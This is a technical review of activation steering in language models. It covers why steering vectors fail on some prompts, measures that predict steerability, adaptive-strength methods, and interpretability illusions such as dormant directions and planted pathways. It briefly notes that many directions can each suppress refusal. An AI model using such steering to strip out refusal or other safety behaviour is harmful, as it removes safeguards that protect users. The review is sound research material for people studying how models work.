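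Better labels also improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. With labels from several forums, latents in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, so part of the gain probably comes from the new concepts being simpler.

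*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *AxBench*, compared ten methods in four models on six concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. No method consistently beat prompting. Affine subspaces (a fixed offset plus combinations of several directions) steered more reliably than single directions, but most of the advantage came from the offset, the average activation on examples of the concept, rather than from the choice of directions. So even for these concepts, a better result with a subspace is weak evidence that the extra dimensions matter.

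### Latents that split and labels that change

Removing a single latent can have little effect even when the latent matters. When an SAE splits one feature into several latents, each is active on only some of the relevant text, so removing one leaves the behaviour intact wherever another is active. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens and recover it from another position. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names*, removing one latent rarely changed a behaviour already known to be tied to it. The researchers relied instead on adding and subtracting latents, which shows what effects a latent can have but not whether the model depends on it. Removing a group of related latents at every token would be a better test of dependence.

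The list of latents also depends on the SAE. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. A count such as 15 assistant latents therefore reflects the particular SAE and filters as much as the model. The conclusion that role-played characters share features with the assistant is better supported, because the researchers found the same pattern in Llama with an independently trained SAE.

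Labels can mislead even when the latent is stable. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset used to interpret it. The same happened with one of the latents shared by different kinds of refusal. Steering can expose a wrong label, because steering with a latent labelled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. This test is less decisive for a broad label such as "assistant", which a judge could apply to many different changes in the text.

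## Why one steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. It tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on two chat models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes.

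### Prompts that move the wrong way

For each question, the researchers took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect. On several datasets, it was negative for almost half the questions. A negative slope doesn't always change the model's answer, because the same answer may still score higher, but a vector with this many negative slopes doesn't control the behaviour reliably.

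The answer format caused some of this variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the desired answer was equally often A or B and, where it applied, equally often "Yes" or "No". The models were still easier to steer towards one letter or word, and which one depended on the dataset. Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee that such influences cancel. If pairs with "Yes" as the desired answer differ by 3 units towards "Yes", while pairs with "No" differ by 2 units towards "No", the average still contains half a unit of "Yes". This helps on questions where the desired answer is "Yes" and gets in the way on the others.

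Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.59 when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same questions in the same format, so the result doesn't show whether a dataset is hard to steer because of the behaviour itself or because of how the questions were written.

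Vectors also tended to transfer somewhat better between two kinds of prompt if the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is inconvenient, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### Directional agreement

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict these failures. They used the same Llama model and 36 datasets. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with rates between 3% and 50% in individual datasets.

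One of their predictors is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the paired differences dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ and their mean, the CAA vector v:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Two sets of differences can have the same average even if the differences in one set agree with each other much more than those in the other. In both halves of the table below, the average difference is (4, 0). The distances show how far each negative activation is from its positive partner before and after steering with that vector.

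| Aligned differences | Before | After | Scattered differences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5.0 | 1.0 | (12, 0) | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| (4, 1) | 4.1 | 1.0 | (4, 8) | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| (4, −1) | 4.1 | 1.0 | (4, −8) | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.0 | (−4, 0) | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The agreement is 0.99 for the aligned set and 0.22 for the scattered set. Adding (4, 0) removes 94% of the average squared distance in the aligned set but only 20% in the scattered set, where it moves the last activation further from its target. Im and Li's proof implies that no other constant vector would do better on average. But scatter is harmful only if it affects the behaviour. If the model's output depended on the first coordinate alone, the vector would work perfectly on (4, 8) and (4, −8).

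Across the 36 datasets, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer questions the wrong way where agreement was higher. Braun's thesis also reports that the individual difference vectors were about twice as long as their mean vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the difference vectors in a dataset have the same length, the agreement is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. So even in the most steerable datasets, roughly three quarters of a typical difference vector's squared length lies outside the steering direction.

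Low agreement goes with smaller effects partly because it makes the steering vector shorter. Differences that point in scattered directions partly cancel when averaged, and the researchers added the average without rescaling it, so datasets with low agreement got a weaker push. This can't be the whole explanation, because a shorter vector would not by itself make more questions move the wrong way.

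Agreement can also increase without improving the steering. When Braun added an instruction for or against the behaviour to the training prompts, the differences aligned much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. A likely reason is that every pair then contained the same two contrasting instructions, so the differences shared whatever distinguishes the two instructions. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing datasets in one format than for choosing between formats.

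### Separability

The other predictor that Braun and colleagues proposed is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. They measured it with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the two sets, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. A higher d′ also correlated with larger steering effects and fewer failures.

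Bhattarai and Alhanai tested such measures more widely in 2026, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two sets:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

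They correlated each measure with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer. They then repeated the analysis with each dataset's average effect removed, and again with each layer's average effect removed.

| Measure | Correlation in individual models | Dataset effects removed | Layer effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
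| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are needed to separate the two sets. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the paired differences fill, but barely predicts steerability. Steerability depends more on how large the average difference is relative to the scatter than on how many dimensions the scatter spans.

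The controls rule out two simple explanations, that some datasets or layers are easier to steer. But the results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown factor could cause both good separation and good steering.

They built artificial activations from one behaviour direction and many interfering features to find out what the signal-to-noise ratio measures. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of interfering features active at once. This suggests that steering fails when the estimated direction is wrong. Braun instead argues that many behaviours have no single direction. The artificial activations can't settle this disagreement because they were built with a true direction.

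More data from the same source would probably not help. In most of the datasets Braun tested, vectors estimated from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors estimated from 500. If the estimated vectors are wrong, the cause is more likely a systematic problem in the examples than a shortage of them.

### Causes of failure

One systematic cause is that the vector contains more than one concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering can also change the probability of other concepts whose representations overlap with the target concept's. If a politeness vector also pushes the model towards agreement, it may work well when the model is asked to thank someone and badly when it is asked to correct someone's mistake.

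The direction that controls a behaviour may also vary with context. If the direction in some context is at an angle θ to the steering vector, adding the vector moves the activation along that direction by only cos θ times the vector's length. The vector therefore has half its intended effect at 60 degrees, and an equally large effect in the wrong direction at 120 degrees.

The results on prompt formats are consistent with this. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats, and the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Datasets that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others, but this was much less true of individual questions. The vector from prompts with five worked examples tended to work where many of the others failed, so a question that can't be steered with one vector may be steerable with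 another. Similarly, in Buchan's work on sycophancy, the framing of the prompt changed how much steering reduced agreement with correct facts. These results don't prove that the behaviour's own direction changes, because the vectors may differ mainly in parts unrelated to the behaviour.

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some concepts, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, lie on a circle instead of a line. Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced and an experimenter wants to move every activation to the next day. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero, so the difference in means is also zero. A rotation of about 51 degrees in the plane of the circle would move every day correctly. A constant vector could still push the model towards a particular day,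 such as Saturday. The idea that behaviours such as corrigibility have curved representations remains speculative. Braun infers non-linearity from low directional agreement, which entangled concepts could also cause.

Even a good direction fails at the wrong strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 target concepts with 50 prompts and many strengths, and left out prompts on which the unsteered model already showed the concept. A judge model sorted the answers into three groups:

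- understeered, if the concept was missing;
- successful, if the answer showed the concept and responded coherently to the prompt;
- oversteered, if the answer was no longer a coherent response.

As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. It averaged 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, so they understate what a well-chosen strength can achieve. But the best strength differed between concepts, and some concepts went from too little steering to too much within a narrow range, so no single strength worked well for all of them. Prompts also mattered, though less than concepts. Surprisingly, simple formatting features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to induce than personas and topics.

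### Strength that depends on the input

Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict from their theory that the strength at which a word becomes most likely varies with the prompt, and suggest adapting the strength accordingly. Hsu and colleagues do this with contextual linear activation steering (CLAS). It keeps a fixed direction r at each layer but computes the strength from the activation:

x′ = x + (c·x + b)r

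They train the vector c and the number b to make ten example answers per task more likely. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary addition, and setting c = −r and b = 0 gives directional ablation.

In the earlier table of scattered differences, steering along the first coordinate with strengths of 12, 4, 4 and −4 would reduce the first and last remaining distances from 8 to 0 and leave the middle two at 8. This assumes that a linear function of the activation can produce those strengths. CLAS can therefore correct a push with the wrong size or sign, but it can't move the activation in a second direction.

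Hsu and colleagues compared fixed and variable strengths on 11 tasks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Direction | Strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a trained probe | Fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| From a trained probe | Variable | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Random | Fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
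| Random | Variable | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| A single coordinate | Fixed | 21.3 | 29.0 | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| A single coordinate | Variable | 47.8 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 |

With probe directions, variable strength beat fixed strength by about 34 percentage points on step-by-step arithmetic and 22 on translation, but by almost nothing on shifting a text's sentiment. It did slightly worse on producing an ornate writing style. Fixed strength therefore seems to suit simple changes of tone. CLAS can also make one part of an answer more positive and another part more negative, which a fixed strength can't do.

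Some of the improvement may come from giving each layer its own strength. A rival method that adapts to the activation but scales all layers by the same number did about as well as fixed steering.

Surprisingly, random directions or single coordinates of the residual stream ("neurons" in the paper) were competitive with probe directions on six of the 11 tasks. This may be because CLAS uses the learned vector c to read information from the activation, while r only determines where it writes the result for later layers to use. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, CLAS learns 131,104 numbers instead of one, so it is closer to a small amount of fine-tuning than to adding a constant vector.

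This gives up an important part of the one-direction account. Control now depends on two directions at each layer, one to read and one to write, and the write direction may be unrelated to the behaviour. Probe directions still steer better on average, and they can also detect the concept.

### Steering in an expanded space

Pham and colleagues change the space in which they compute the direction. Their method, HiDRA, multiplies an activation x by a random matrix A, which usually gives a longer list of numbers. It then applies a function σ that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a fraction such as 0.5. The researchers compute a difference in means d in this expanded space, add it there and map the result back:

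x′ = A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ax) + αd)

Here A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, reverses the multiplication by A. Because σ⁻¹ stretches negative numbers, the same d produces different shifts for different activations.

The expanded space can reveal differences that the ordinary average misses. Suppose that casual texts have values of −1 and 1 on some coordinate, and formal texts have values of −3 and 3. Both averages are zero. Applying σ with a fraction of 0.5 turns the casual values into −0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.25, and the formal values into −1.5 and 3, with an average of 0.75. The difference in means is now 0.5. But adding 0.5 to the casual values and mapping back gives 0 and 1.5 rather than −3 and 3, so steering doesn't reproduce the wider spread of the formal texts.

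On multiple-choice questions about six behaviours in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, HiDRA gave stronger control than CAA and a method based on sparse autoencoders in 11 of 12 comparisons. For corrigibility, HiDRA raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.44 to 0.83 or lowered it to 0.09, depending on the steering direction, while CAA raised it to 0.79 or lowered it to 0.19. But the researchers tried only two strengths in each direction, and the same α can produce a larger push in one space than in another. For truthfulness, HiDRA's gains over the competing method were about two percentage points on roughly 40 test questions. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether HiDRA moved fewer prompts the wrong way.

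HiDRA uses a single direction only in the expanded space. In the model's own activation space, the shift varies with the input, so no single vector describes it.

### Predicting success

Directional agreement and separability give one score for a whole dataset, so they can't tell a developer which prompts will fail. Fan and colleagues try to predict the outcome for each prompt from the first few tokens of a steered answer. Their method has three steps:

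1. Generate up to six tokens with steering.
2. Run the model on the same text without steering, so that any difference in activations comes from the vector.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several tokens and layers, and use an ensemble of decision trees to predict whether the full answer will be understeered, successful or oversteered.

With difference-in-means vectors, the predictor had a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three outcomes equally. Plain accuracy would be misleading because successes are so rare that a predictor could score well without identifying any. Oversteering was the easiest outcome to predict. The researchers also used the predictor to search for a good steering strength, and report nearly optimal results with a small fraction of the usual generation compute.

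This approach still uses the vector, but whether steering works depends on the combination of model, concept, prompt and strength, not on the direction alone. The predictor can help find a strength that works, but if the vector points the wrong way for a prompt, choosing a different positive strength will not fix it.

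## What a successful steering experiment does not prove

Suppose that adding a vector to a model's activations makes its replies more polite. It is tempting to draw three conclusions:

- moving activations along this direction makes the model more polite;
- no other direction does the same;
- the model uses this direction when it is polite without steering.

A successful steering experiment shows that changing a model's activations along one direction can change a behaviour. It does not show that this is the only direction that can do so, and earlier results show that for some behaviours it isn't. Many directions in a refusal cone can each suppress refusal, and Braun found that different prompt formats give distinct vectors that steer about equally well. Showing that the model itself uses the direction requires other evidence, because an intervention can produce a behaviour through a mechanism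 that the model never uses on its own.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector cannot be unique even in principle. For a weak push, the change in the model's scores for the next token is roughly proportional to the vector v:

new scores ≈ old scores + αJv

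The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry measures how strongly a token's score responds to a small change in one of those numbers. If J maps a vector n to zero, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n steer identically.

For example, suppose activations have three numbers and the model's output scores depend only on the first two. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the activations then has exactly the same effect on the scores as adding (1, 2, 5), although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.41. They would not be equally good monitors, because a projection onto (1, 2, 5) mostly reflects the third number, which doesn't affect the scores.

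Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For each trait, they computed a difference in means, v, and made a second vector by adding a random perpendicular vector to v. They scored the replies with automatic classifiers and compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was between 0.06 and 0.19. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was at most about 0.25.

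The algebra is correct, but exact equivalence is hard to achieve because J differs from prompt to prompt, and v and v + n are equivalent only if J maps n to zero on every prompt. If J maps only changes in the third number to zero on one prompt, and only changes in the second on another, no nonzero vector maps to zero on both. Models also have many more vocabulary tokens than numbers in an activation, so J has more rows than columns and need not map the same nonzero direction to zero on all prompts.

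The paper estimates that 86% to 94% of activation space is invisible. But it bases this estimate on how many directions the activations varied along over 200 prompts, not on J. Pushing activations along a direction can have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can show at most 199 directions of variation, so most of a space with thousands of dimensions would have shown no variation anyway.

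In a test with vectors of equal length, adding a perpendicular vector to v still shifted the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as v itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that a random vector shifted the scores even more, but it replaced v instead of being added to it. The larger shift therefore includes the loss of v's own effect, which is enough to explain the difference.

A small d between v and v + n is also weak evidence that they have equivalent effects unless v itself has a large effect. Suppose that politeness averages 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with v and 0.51 with v + n, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The d between the two vectors is only 0.05, but neither vector changed politeness much. If the averages were 0.50, 0.90 and 0.89, the same d would be good evidence of equivalence. The paper plots trait scores at several steering strengths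 but gives no effect size for v compared with no steering.

This also weakens the comparison with PCA. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the similarity of −0.54 would have been 0.54 if the software had returned the opposite vector. If two vectors that partly oppose each other gave similar sentiment scores, a simple explanation is that neither changed sentiment much.

In a later test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variation in the classifier scores, but more variation increases the spread that d divides by, which should make d smaller. Their experiments therefore don't establish that the vectors are equivalent. The warning against assuming that v is unique still holds, because v + n steers almost as v does if n has only a small effect.

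### An intervention through a dormant direction

Whether the model itself uses a direction is a separate question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied it with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. To patch along a direction v, an experimenter gives the activation x the same projection on v as an activation y from another prompt:

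x′ = x + (v·y − v·x)v

Suppose we run a model on one prompt but patch its activation, replacing the component along a direction v with its value from another prompt. If the model then behaves as if it had read the other prompt, v seems to carry the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can pass this test by combining two unrelated parts. A *disconnected* part differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* part could affect the output but normally has the same value on both prompts. The difference in the disconnected part determines how far the patch moves the activation along v, and this movement also changes the dormant part, which affects the output.

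Their smallest example is a network that turns its input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. Only the third value carries the input to the output. When the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with an input of 5, patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, although the third value has not changed.

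Makelov and colleagues then found a case in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gave something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. The researchers looked for this signal in that MLP and in the residual stream, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent.

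The table shows how much of the right name's advantage over the repeated name each patch removed, measured in log-odds. A value above 100% means the model favours the repeated name on average. For the MLP, the "ignored part" is the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that the three main name-copying heads don't use in computing their attention.

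| What the researchers patched | Advantage removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. If the MLP direction carried the signal, this should have moved the model towards the wrong name. DAS even found an effective direction after the researchers had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

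### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a direction the model really uses can have a component that later weights ignore, since nothing forces the activations a network produces to line up with the directions that later layers read. Losing the effect after removing that component would then not prove an illusion.

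Their example is the third value in the small network, which carries the signal by Makelov's own account. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

This calculation keeps the remainder at its reduced length, but Makelov's code, as the reply notes, rescales it to length one. The rescaled patch changes the output from 1 to 5, so the correct direction passes, contrary to the reply's claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. The illusory direction passes too, because the network has a single output and both directions leave the same remainder. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in larger networks, though the general point about overlap is sound.

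Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a false discovery, because the MLP patch changed only about 4% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Their second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more open to criticism. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce.

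The dispute matters less for most behaviour directions than for directions that researchers find by optimisation. A dormant part has nearly the same value in both sets of examples, so a difference in means contains little of it. Behaviour directions also usually lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. In GPT-2, they found no subspace after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. This is evidence against the large invisible space that Venkatesh and Kurapath propose, at least in that model.

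### Linking two active but unrelated directions

The same kind of error can occur when neither direction is dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained interventions to make a model follow a rule it doesn't normally follow, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, changing the apparent gender of the subject then shifted the verb between singular and plural. The intervention used a direction that separates the subjects by gender to control another direction that affects the verb. This required a slightly more flexible method than ordinary DAS, which was much less effective.

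Sutter and colleagues conclude that two dimensions of the activations in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 are sufficient to control its answers to two-digit addition problems, but not necessary for addition. Intervening on these dimensions changed the tens digit as if the "carry the one" step had been switched on or off. But removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the network might have compensated for the loss.

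Detection and control can come from different parts of the same behaviour direction. Suppose the direction is (0.71, 0.71), harmful and harmless requests differ only in the first coordinate, and only the second coordinate affects refusal. Projections onto the direction separate the requests, and adding it makes the model refuse, but the model doesn't use the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse.

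### How often interventions use the wrong pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions had depended on them.

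In a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. The share was between 6% and 25% when every neuron stayed within its usual range.

Checking whether an altered activation looked unusual did not expose successes that came through the wrong pathway. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting them. A score below 0.5 means that these activations tended to be closer to natural ones than the activations from genuine successes were.

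In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was at most 0.2% for interventions that added up to five times the difference in means. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on such neurons.

On the planted pathways, their check caught 80% to 94% of the cases that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. The tasks were also simple choices between two words. The results make the crudest kind of illusion unlikely in ordinary steering, but they don't rule out subtler illusions or show how often those occur when steering refusal or persona.

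### Steering vectors larger than natural changes

An intervention can also differ in size from the model's own computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. They built a steering vector from the average outputs of attention heads on correct prompts and used it to restore the task. For comparison, they copied the activations from a correct prompt into the shuffled one at every later layer.

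| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5 7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the chosen strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Random direction as long as the steering vector | 18% | −32% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Another task's vector worked better than the correct task's vector in Qwen, producing 67% of the reference effect, but had no clear effect in Llama.

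In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the steering vectors did not recreate the activation that the model reaches when it performs the task normally. But the researchers tested only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, and they intervened only at the last token. The model may spread its natural representation of the task over several tokens or layers. The result also doesn't apply to every steering vector. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding the average difference between the activations that their two sets of prompts naturally produce, without rescaling it.

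A more demanding experiment in the same paper shows a model that does use the edited value. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed part of the state in the activations but left the written text alone.

For example, suppose a model has stored the number 3 and an experimenter changes it to 4. The model should then answer 8 when told to "double it" and 5 when told to "add one". A vector that merely pushed the model towards answering "8" would do so after both instructions.

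The Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after edits in random subspaces. When the move was changed, the result changed to match. A steering vector made from attention-head outputs also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases in the first version, although at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the edited subspace. The two interventions would have looked much alike to someone who saw only the model's answers.

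### What stronger evidence looks like

To show that a model normally uses a direction, researchers should start with activations recorded without steering. If the model uses the direction, the position of its activations along that direction should predict what it does next, even when prompts are similar in topic and wording. This test helps identify dormant directions, along which activations hardly vary without an intervention. Prediction alone isn't enough, because some directions predict whether a statement is true but work poorly for steering.

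If adding a direction strengthens a behaviour, ablating it should also weaken that behaviour. Without this check, the carry experiment would have looked like a real discovery. However, an ablation that has no effect doesn't rule the direction out, because other components may compensate for its removal.

The strongest evidence comes from identifying the components that write the direction and those that read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their residual-stream direction in GPT-2. In ordinary runs, the direction clearly separated the two orders of names, and it was written to by the heads already known to signal that order. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to. This would be hard to explain if the direction were an artifact of the search method.

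Broad behaviours have no such detailed account to check against, but researchers can still test whether a direction has the effects its supposed meaning implies. Zhao and colleagues did this by reversing the meaning of "Certainly" and "No" to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. A direction for harmfulness should change the answer to any question about harm, however the answer is worded.

### Evidence from frontier models

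The experiments on patching, planted pathways and vector size all used GPT-2 or open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they give little direct evidence about frontier models. The effect of scale is also unclear. In Liu and Chen's work on verb agreement, at most 7% of DAS's successes went through the out-of-range pathways in GPT-2, compared with 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5 7B. Illusions may become more common with size, but these models also differ in other ways, and on the pronoun task the share was already at least 90% in GPT-2.

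Developers have shown they can steer larger commercial models. OpenAI's toxic persona latent in GPT-4o passes versions of the first two checks, natural variation and agreement between addition and removal. Nine other latents also worked in both directions, so it isn't unique. GPT-4o is also now well behind the frontier.

Outside researchers can't repeat these tests on closed models, because the tests require access to the activations. A laboratory that reports a steering result could make it much more informative by also publishing how the vector's length compared with that of natural changes, what random vectors of the same length did, and whether ablation had the opposite effect.
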